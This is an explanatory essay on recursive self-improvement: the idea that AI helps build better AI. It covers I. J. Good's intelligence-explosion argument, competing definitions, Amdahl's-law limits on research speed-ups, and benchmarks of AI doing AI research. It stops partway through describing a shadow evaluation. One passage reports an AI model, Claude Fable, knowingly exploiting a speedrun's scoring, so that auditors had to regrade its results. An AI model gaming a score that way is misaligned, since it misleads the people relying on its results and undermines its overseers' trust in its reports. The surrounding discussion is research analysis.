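# Recursive self-improvement: AI systems that help design better AI, and the argument for a rapid feedback cycle around AGI

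## What does it mean for AI to improve AI?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. A mild form already exists: AI systems write part of the code for their successors, run experiments on new training methods, and have found faster ways to do the arithmetic inside neural networks. Interest in RSI comes from a bolder forecast that this help will keep growing until, around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can), the cycle is fast enough to produce years of progress in months. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is, partly about the facts and partly about what words mean. Both disagreements are easier to follow with some knowledge of how AI systems are built.

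### How a new model comes about

The most capable AI systems, called frontier models, are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts, piece by piece, what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has wide knowledge but is awkward to use, because it has learned to continue text rather than to answer questions or finish tasks.

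In post-training, the company trains the network further on examples of good answers, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and on large sets of problems, usually in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result and reward success. Running the finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff, is called inference, and it also needs chips.

Most of the research happens before the big training run. Researchers think of a new way to clean the data, arrange the network or adjust the weights, try it on a small model, and compare the results with those of an unchanged model. Many of these ideas fail. AI laboratories often use a large part of their computing power for such experiments, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). An AI system can help by suggesting ideas, writing the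 code, monitoring the trials or interpreting the results.

Models improve through two broad kinds of progress, in hardware and in software. Hardware progress means more or faster chips, and its pace depends on factories, power supplies and investment. Software progress means getting more out of the same chips through better algorithms, data, code and training methods. A common measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. If a tenth of the computing now suffices, efficiency has risen tenfold. By one simple measure they give, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year. This figure covers only one modest skill. A fuller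 measure would include what models can do with their knowledge, as well as methods whose benefit depends on the size of the model.

The forecast of a very fast cycle rests mainly on software. A company can try a better training method on machines it already owns, perhaps the same day, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first. AI can also help design chips, which forms a separate, slower feedback loop.

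### Good's argument

The idea is much older than these methods. Later writers quote the version in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, drafted the paper in 1963, and it appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, he argued, provided it was "docile enough to tell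 us how to keep it under control".

Good also answered an objection from the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

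In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) made an earlier form of the same argument and gave a reason to expect the change to be sudden. He supposed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He wanted that period to be longer, to give people a chance to adapt.

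These guesses have a mixed record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. The critical-size idea has also held up poorly, since AI systems became useful to AI researchers and others while still far from able to replace them. But Good also expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that learned through positive and negative reinforcement, which roughly describes present practice. He expected that, until such a machine arrived, people and machines working closely together would do the best intellectual work.

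The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", which Cunningham and colleagues single out. Good's premises establish that the machine could design a better machine, but not how much better, at what cost or how soon, nor anything about the machine after that. If each generation can add only half as much improvement as the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first gain, however many generations follow. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why the explosion might not happen: new ideas may become harder to find, and the loop may have to wait for other inputs, such as computing power or data.

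### One program or many builders

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. A first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including creating AI. This description doesn't specify who or what does the creating, which people have pictured in two rather different ways.

The older idea centres on a single program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit devoted to the safe development of very advanced AI, described a "seed AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) as one "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". In his default scenario, one such system would become superintelligent and then develop extremely advanced technology about as fast as physical conditions allow. He considered this the most likely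 outcome as well as the prudent one to plan for. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky founded, gives the common shorthand of an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Each time the program replaces a clumsy part of itself, it gets slightly better at finding others. This differs from ordinary technical progress because the inventor changes along with the invention, whereas human brains have stayed much the same as human knowledge has grown.

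In the second picture, many AI systems and many people share the work. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a version in which AI is a large collection of services, each with its own task, instead of one agent with its own goals. According to the blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report, several services might each be good at some part of AI research, but human researchers would still have to apply the results and build something new. Automating every part would be possible in theory, but people would prefer other options.

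In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested paying less attention to an AI that edits itself and more to AIs that advance AI research in general. He pointed out that developers retrain modern models, and that copying a model is so easy that there is little difference between an AI improving itself and building a successor. Good (1962) had similarly remarked that if several machines communicated tightly enough, it would be a matter of definition whether they were one machine or several.

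The available evidence is of AI helping people develop new AI systems, rather than of a program understanding and rewriting itself. The source code of a frontier model is short and does little by itself. The model's abilities are stored in its weights, which nobody can read and revise like a program, so developers normally make improvements by changing the training recipe, and the results appear only after another round of training. Ord's examples fit this pattern. Researchers used AI in 2016 to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing. More recently, AI has helped write the code of new AI systems and has run experiments to improve them step by step.

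Drexler's expectation that nobody would choose to automate the whole process now looks less likely to hold. Ord observes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its successor, and that they both hope and fear this would radically accelerate progress. If these companies succeed, the two pictures could converge. Even then, the loop would depend on training runs, experiments and data centres, any of which can slow it down, so estimates of speed that assume a program editing its own code do not apply.

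### Three meanings of one term

Cunningham and colleagues think that Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may well have coined it. People now use it for at least three different things. Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sorted the uses in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. All the uses involve feedback in which the abilities of models help to improve models. The researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Favaro and Clark (Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic) reserve it for AI that improves itself fully autonomously. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage gain per year keeps rising.

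Suppose AI agents at a laboratory write nearly all the training code and run trials overnight, while people choose the questions and approve the results. A new model now takes five months instead of six. Anna says recursive self-improvement has begun, because she uses the term for any feedback in which AI helps improve AI. Ben says it hasn't, because he uses the term only for research done without people. They can agree on every fact about the laboratory and still disagree about this. Now suppose the laboratory hands all of its research to AI, and a new model still arrives every five months, better than the last by the same percentage. Ben now agrees with Anna. A colleague who uses the term as Lambert does would say they are both wrong, because that definition requires growth faster than exponential.

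The example also shows that full automation and acceleration are separate matters. Research could become fully automatic and still progress at a steady rate, or it could accelerate for some time while people still do part of the work.

Ord's usage is deliberately wide. It takes in cases where people do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The AI may improve its own files or build an entirely new system, and the gains may explode, multiply the speed of progress by some fixed amount or quickly fizzle out. The advantage of so loose a term is that it prejudges nothing, provided that the stronger claims have names of their own:

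- Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can do every task in that research at least as well and as cheaply as people. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company might reach this point and keep its researchers anyway, because of regulation or slow adoption.
- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs.
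- An intelligence explosion, in ordinary usage, is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for something stricter, a rise to infinity in finite time. That is a property of certain equations, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to behave that way. The equation would stop fitting before then.

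### The argument in six steps

Good's version of the argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual task. The present-day version starts from AI that does part of the work of improving AI, and it needs more premises. It has six steps, including the conclusion.

1. **AI does a growing share of AI research.** The share has to grow beyond writing code, into deciding which experiments are worth running and which results to trust. Researchers call that judgement research taste, and a lasting lack of it would keep people in the loop.

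2. **This speeds up software progress.** More work done is not automatically more progress made. A team that writes its code ten times faster may simply spend longer waiting for chips on which to test it. Whitfill and Cunningham consider this link, from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress, the most uncertain in their model.

3. **Better software yields more and better AI research labour.** More, because the same chips can run more copies of a model that needs less computing: Ord treats the total amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency, so doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce. Better, because the next model may also be more intelligent. Several recent mathematical treatments count only the first effect, and Ord suggests that what they describe is really a "labour explosion" and perhaps a lower bound on what could happen.

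4. **The gain outweighs rising difficulty and bottlenecks.** In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, as Cunningham and colleagues report, steady progress has needed an ever-increasing amount of research effort. The extra AI labour from each round of progress therefore has to more than make up for the extra effort that the next round demands, a balance that economists express in a growth equation. If it doesn't, AI gives research a push and the push fades.

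5. **Each turn of the loop is short.** Ord calls the time from one AI system to the improved one that continues the work the generation time. Suppose every turn doubles some measure of ability. Ten turns then multiply it about a thousandfold, which takes ten months if a turn lasts a month and ten years if it lasts a year.

6. **The result is a rapid rise in general ability.** An AI could become superb at making training runs cheaper without getting much better at medicine or law. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" ability at AI research from the "broad" ability that matters to the rest of the economy. Whether a broad rise would come suddenly or over years is the subject of a long dispute about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

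Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold, and each failure leads to a quite different future. If research gets harder faster than AI labour grows, AI becomes one more good research tool, like the computer. If each cycle of improvement takes years, progress may accelerate, but governments and companies will have warning. If the gains stay narrow, AI laboratories could advance quickly in AI research while hospitals and law firms notice little change. The first two steps don't require AI to replace anyone, so the feedback loop can begin while people still lead the research.

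## How could AI speed up research that people still lead?

At the leading AI companies, people still choose the research questions and approve the results, while AI systems do a growing share of the work in between. How much this can speed up research depends partly on how fast the AI works, but often more on how much work it leaves for people.

### Why AI companies start with their own research

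In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give four reasons why AI may take over AI research before most other work. The companies that build AI also do this research, so they have unmatched data on their own workflows and know them better than anyone. The work is also mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors.

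AI can test its own ideas in software because almost every stage of the work takes place on a computer, as the economist Alex Oettl (2026) notes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*. It can therefore repeat the whole cycle thousands of times, whereas new drugs and new chips eventually need a physical test.

With a clear measure of success, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a programming environment) can change a training program and check whether the model now learns faster. Developers can then use the same measure to reward the next agent during training. But this kind of training favours whatever is easy to score. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. That is a reason to expect AI to master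 coding well before it can choose good research questions.

Competition is much of the motive. Pachocki says OpenAI is steering its research towards RSI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He thinks the company could make its models better at mathematics research, for example, but it gives that lower priority. Yet he doesn't claim that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the research community as a whole, especially in the short term. A company can hold both views if it expects its rivals to go ahead anyway. Talent is also expensive. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* mentions pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after staff.

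### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has set target dates for AI that can do research. The Information reported that, in a livestream in autumn 2025, Pachocki predicted AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second.

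OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. The automated researcher OpenAI plans for 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI judged its success by its own measurements, and other figures it published with the announcement show how much direction the intern needs. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. These figures are consistent with the definition, which requires only work under human direction. But to get from the intern to the researcher, the AI would have to decide which tasks are worth doing, as well as work on longer ones.

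### One project from idea to decision

Suppose Mei, a researcher at an AI company, suspects that a model would learn more from the same amount of computing if its training data contained fewer near-identical web pages. Without AI, testing this would take 20 days of her work. The numbers in this example are invented, but the stages are typical.

| Stage | Mei's days without AI | What AI can take over | What stays with Mei |
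|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1 | Suggesting and ranking ideas | Choosing this one |
| Code | 8 | Writing and debugging the filter, preparing the data | Saying what the filter should do |
| Experiment | 3 | Starting the trial runs, watching for failures | Setting a limit on computing |
| Analysis | 5 | Comparing runs, drawing charts, drafting an explanation | Asking for further checks |
| Decision | 3 | Setting out the options | Judging whether to trust the result and use the filter in the next big training run |

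AI contributes more to some of these stages than to others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reported significant gains in coding but only limited data on how well AI could monitor and repair training runs. Six months later, OpenAI said its researchers were using agents notably more to monitor runs and get technical help. Several of its teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

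Decision-making is the part of research that people have delegated least to AI. According to OpenAI, its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI agents can do the coding, experiment and analysis in Mei's project ten times faster than she can, and the few instructions she gives along the way take no time. That work then takes 1.6 days instead of 16. Mei still spends four days on the idea and the decision, so the whole project takes 5.6 days instead of 20. It is only about 3.6 times faster because AI speeds up 80% of the work, not all of it.

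The same calculation works for any project. Let the original time be 1, let p be the share of the work that AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster AI does that share. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the AI's share now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. As the AI gets faster, p/s shrinks towards zero but 1 − p stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 5 for Mei's project.

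| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

At Mei's stage, giving AI more of the work helps more than making the AI faster. If the agents worked 20 times as fast as she does instead of 10 times, her overall speed-up would rise from 3.6 to 4.2. If they stayed at 10 times her speed but took over half of her remaining four days of work, it would rise to 5.3.

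The formula leaves out any new work that AI creates. If Mei needed two extra days to check the agents' work, the project would take 7.6 days and the speed-up would fall to 2.6. The formula also counts only working time, not the hours that trial runs take on the chips.

### Faster tasks, more output, faster progress

Discussions of AI in research often mix up how much faster a task gets done, how much a person produces, and how fast AI itself improves.

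AI can raise a researcher's output without shortening any project, because the researcher is free to work on other projects while the agents work. In Mei's project, the uplift on each task that AI takes over is ten, but her output can rise by a different amount. Each project needs only four days of her attention, so in 20 days she could complete five projects instead of one, provided she can switch between them without losing time. Even if the agents were no faster than she is, she could still produce five times as much if she had enough of them to keep five projects going at once.

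Measures of output can also overstate gains in productivity. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark report that the company's typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but say this almost certainly exaggerates the true gain.

Running five times as many projects wouldn't make AI improve five times as fast, either. Mei would presumably have tried her best idea first, a colleague might be testing the same one, and all the projects need chips. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical company with ten times as many researchers, most of them automated. Its yearly efficiency gains might grow tenfold, but they might only double, or rise by a fifth, if the human researchers had already been finding most of the worthwhile gains. OpenAI likewise doesn't expect its overall progress to keep pace with its output of code and experiments, because research has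 many other potential bottlenecks.

### Research taste and review

Research taste is the human bottleneck that researchers discuss most. Favaro and Clark think people still have the advantage there. Taste is harder to train than coding because the feedback is slow and incomplete. It may take months to learn whether a research direction works, and nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have produced.

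AI models show signs of progress in choosing the next step in research. When Anthropic selected moments where its researchers had taken a wrong turn, its best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. Where the researchers had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

Favaro and Clark respond to the worry about taste by arguing that it may matter less than people think, because paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But even a laboratory that makes only small improvements needs taste to choose which of many possible tests to run. Favaro and Clark also suggest that AI may eventually acquire taste, as it acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny, though they admit it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it.

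Hyperdimensional adds a less cerebral obstacle: dividing scarce computing power among research directions involves office politics, which seems much harder to automate than coding.

Review is the other bottleneck, and it grows as AI produces more work. At Anthropic, human code review became a constraint once engineers began to submit more code, so an AI reviewer now reads proposed changes too. In a retrospective test, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. This is useful because human engineers had missed those bugs, but the AI would still have missed most of them.

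Review may get harder as automation spreads. Chan and colleagues warn in their paper on measurement that researchers who no longer do the hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Mei's extra two days of checking could then become three or four, or she could stop checking properly. Skipping the checks would look like a speed-up until a bad result was used in a large training run.

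### Weak links and O-rings

Economists have a broader version of this argument, based on weak links. When every task is essential, the scarcest one limits the total, however plentiful the others become. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this idea in a model of the whole economy. In a simple version of the model, total production can't exceed the output of any one task, even if the output of every other task is infinite.

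In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices, a routine step in statistics, at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The example shows how strongly tasks can limit progress when machines can't do them. It is weaker evidence about AI, which may also learn to choose hypotheses.

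A related argument is that automating some tasks can improve the quality of the rest. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one badly done step can ruin everything, and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by aleximas, explains that this "focus effect" can raise output even if the machine does its own tasks slightly worse than the worker did.

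For instance, suppose a researcher spends ten hours on each of four tasks and does each at quality 1. If the quality of the result is the product of the four, it is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over two of the tasks, but does them at a quality of only 0.6. The researcher can now spend 20 hours on each of the other two, which in this simple model doubles their quality. The result is 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 1.44, a gain of 44%. If the AI reached only 0.5, there would be no gain, and below that the result would be worse. Real work doesn't keep improving in proportion to the hours spent on it, so the true gain would probably be smaller. Still, the example shows why people's remaining tasks can become more valuable as AI takes over the rest.

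Where AI's tasks fall in a project also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it. In their model, giving AI a step that people do better can even be worthwhile if this completes an unbroken chain of AI steps. Mei's agents can write the code, run the experiment and analyze the results without a handoff. If she had to run the experiment herself, the work would change hands twice more.

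### Moving people to the remaining work

Amdahl's law assumes that a company keeps the same resources on each remaining task, but the company could move the people and money that AI frees to those tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much difference this makes. Suppose machines do tasks that account for a third of a research budget, and they become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5, because two thirds of the work remains. But the company can now spend its whole budget on the remaining work, 1.5 times as much as before, so it finishes that work 1.5 times faster. The total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

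The limit on how much AI can speed up research rises steeply as AI takes over more human tasks. In another of Benjamin Jones's examples, machines again start with a third of the budget, and infinitely capable AI then takes over some of the tasks people do. Progress per dollar can become at most 4 times as fast if AI takes over a quarter of those tasks, 10 times as fast if it takes over about half, and 225 times as fast if it takes over 90%.

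These are upper limits on the initial gain, before further discoveries get harder to make. They also depend on how tightly the tasks constrain one another. Jones's value for this matches an earlier estimate for the median scientific field, but that estimate came from differences between human researchers, not between machines. The calculation also assumes that people do the remaining work as well as they did their old work. A company can probably turn many of its programmers into code reviewers, but it can't give them good research taste by reassigning them.

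Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, never acquires good research taste, people who spend most of their time setting directions can each steer far more work than before. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once. How many agents one person can supervise depends on how often the agents need help. A researcher can supervise many agents if each needs attention once a day, but only a few if each asks a question every half hour.

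Anthropic describes the result as "compounding acceleration", which is a stronger claim. If people continue to do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law allows the same staff to work at most 20 times faster, and their speed then levels off. AI assistance alone can keep raising that limit only if the human share keeps shrinking. The limit is 50 times at a 2% share and 100 times at 1%.

### When AI takes over the last human task

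Once people have no essential work left, 1 − p is zero and the formula reduces to s. The total speed-up then equals the AI's speed advantage over people, and human labour no longer limits it. How large this final jump is depends on how fast the AI already is. If people still do 1% of the work and AI is ten times faster than they are, handing over that 1% raises the total speed-up from 9.2 to 10. If AI is a thousand times faster, handing it over raises the speed-up from 91 to 1,000.

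A fully automated laboratory can also expand its research workforce without recruiting and training people. It can run more copies of its AI whenever it has the chips or makes the AI more efficient. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

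Companies have a particular reason to automate the last task. As aleximas points out, an employer that automates one of a worker's twenty tasks still needs the worker for the other nineteen, but automating the only task left saves the whole wage. But a company might deliberately leave that task to a person. Pachocki wants to find ways to keep people involved in the improvement process. If their approval is more than a formality, it will take time and slow the research.

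AI can move gradually from assisting researchers to replacing them, doing more of the work and doing it faster. OpenAI's intern and researcher are two stages in that shift. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the economy, automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up long before automation is complete, but it explodes only if the last weak links disappear. Full automation of AI research and AGI could arrive at different times. AI could take over every task in AI research before it can do all other intellectual work, or a company could have AGI and still require Mei's signature before each big training run.

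## Which parts of AI research can AI do on its own?

AI is far better at some parts of AI research than at others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has split a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI automates. Experiments provide firmer evidence than these ratings. The tasks they test range from speeding up training code, which a computer can score in minutes, to writing a research paper, which can take an expert days to judge. AI agents now beat skilled people at speeding up code, but in one unusually thorough test of paper-writing, experts rejected every paper the agents wrote.

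For the feedback loop, it also matters whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Few experiments go that far.

### Beating a fixed score

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code to make it as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would take four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

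The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all worked on the same task. The human figure covers only about one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, shows why the time limit matters. Agents and human experts worked on the same seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents, because they made better use of the extra time. Those agents are long out of date, but the pattern is a reason to check how much time the humans had whenever an AI outperforms them.

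PostTrainBench is closer to an AI company's daily work. An agent has a fixed amount of time to train a small language model to do better on a set of question-answering tests. Clark (2026) reported in *ImportAI 449* that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 within roughly six months. According to *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary of such tests, the best agents reached 25% to 28% by spring 2026, while models that people had tuned reached 51%.

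Researchers also use "speedruns", public contests to train a small model to a set standard in the least time or the fewest steps. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have beaten a human baseline in one of these. The company Prime Intellect gave agents a training script that needed 3,290 steps and told them only that a better method existed. The most effective changes refined the optimiser, the rule that sets how far to shift each weight. People have made deeper changes in the same contest. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of Muon, an optimiser from original mathematical work in 2024 that cut training time by 21%.

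The same post describes an AI system that improved a piece of chip-level code for AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, by more than 15% over the best human version. The expert engineers who set the task called the AI's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Better execution is valuable because so much of AI research depends on it, but the AI did not come up with a new idea here.

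An agent can also cheat a fixed score. Anthropic's model Claude Fable found real improvements when it tried a speedrun for a small image classifier, but the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that an audit traced part of the apparent gain to changes that exploited the scoring. The model made some of these changes knowingly and others apparently without realising it, and people had to do a lot of regrading. Automatic scoring therefore still needs human checking, especially with a capable agent.

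### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale by asking how long they take people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is one half. If H is this horizon and t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

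chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and a model has a 12-hour horizon. It then has an 80% chance of finishing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 48-hour one.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can't reach a long horizon by doing a thousand one-hour problems in a row, because each task has to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily split up.

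*Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives the first five values in this table. The last comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports.

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
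| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. The recent trend is faster, and Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Horizons grow more than threefold a year at the slower rate and tenfold at the faster one. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

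These values have become less certain as they have grown. To find the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and it had few left for the newest models. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. But paying several experts to spend weeks on each long task is expensive, so METR has to estimate more of the times humans take instead of measuring them.

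*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because if all the human times are twice as long as they should be, all the horizons are too, and they still double at the same rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the doubling time more. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

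Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time can stay steady even if growth in the underlying ability speeds up or slows down.

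The biggest question about METR's time horizon is how well it applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can usually be scored by a computer. The human times come from people who, like new hires, were unfamiliar with the project, and someone who knew it would have been quicker. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

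Data from AI companies show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of AI's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style values from a general index of ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The likelier explanation is that tidy tasks and real projects are different kinds of work, so AI could have a week-long horizon on tidy tasks and a horizon of an hour or two on real projects.

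AI can complete some real research projects with little human help. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But GPT-6 fails to solve some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

### Original research

There is no automatic measure of a research paper's quality, so several teams have relied on peer review. The best-known attempt is the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. A paper on it appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. The team submitted three papers by the system's second version to blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew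 it, as agreed beforehand.

Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a weak test. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers cheaply and report only those that are accepted, although Sakana disclosed all three of its attempts.

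Kirgis and colleagues therefore ran what they call a shadow evaluation instead. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control the "personas" a language model can adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from the old. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run Claude, further credit for experiments and full access to the internet. The people who had spent months on the same questions then graded the results from 1 to 6.

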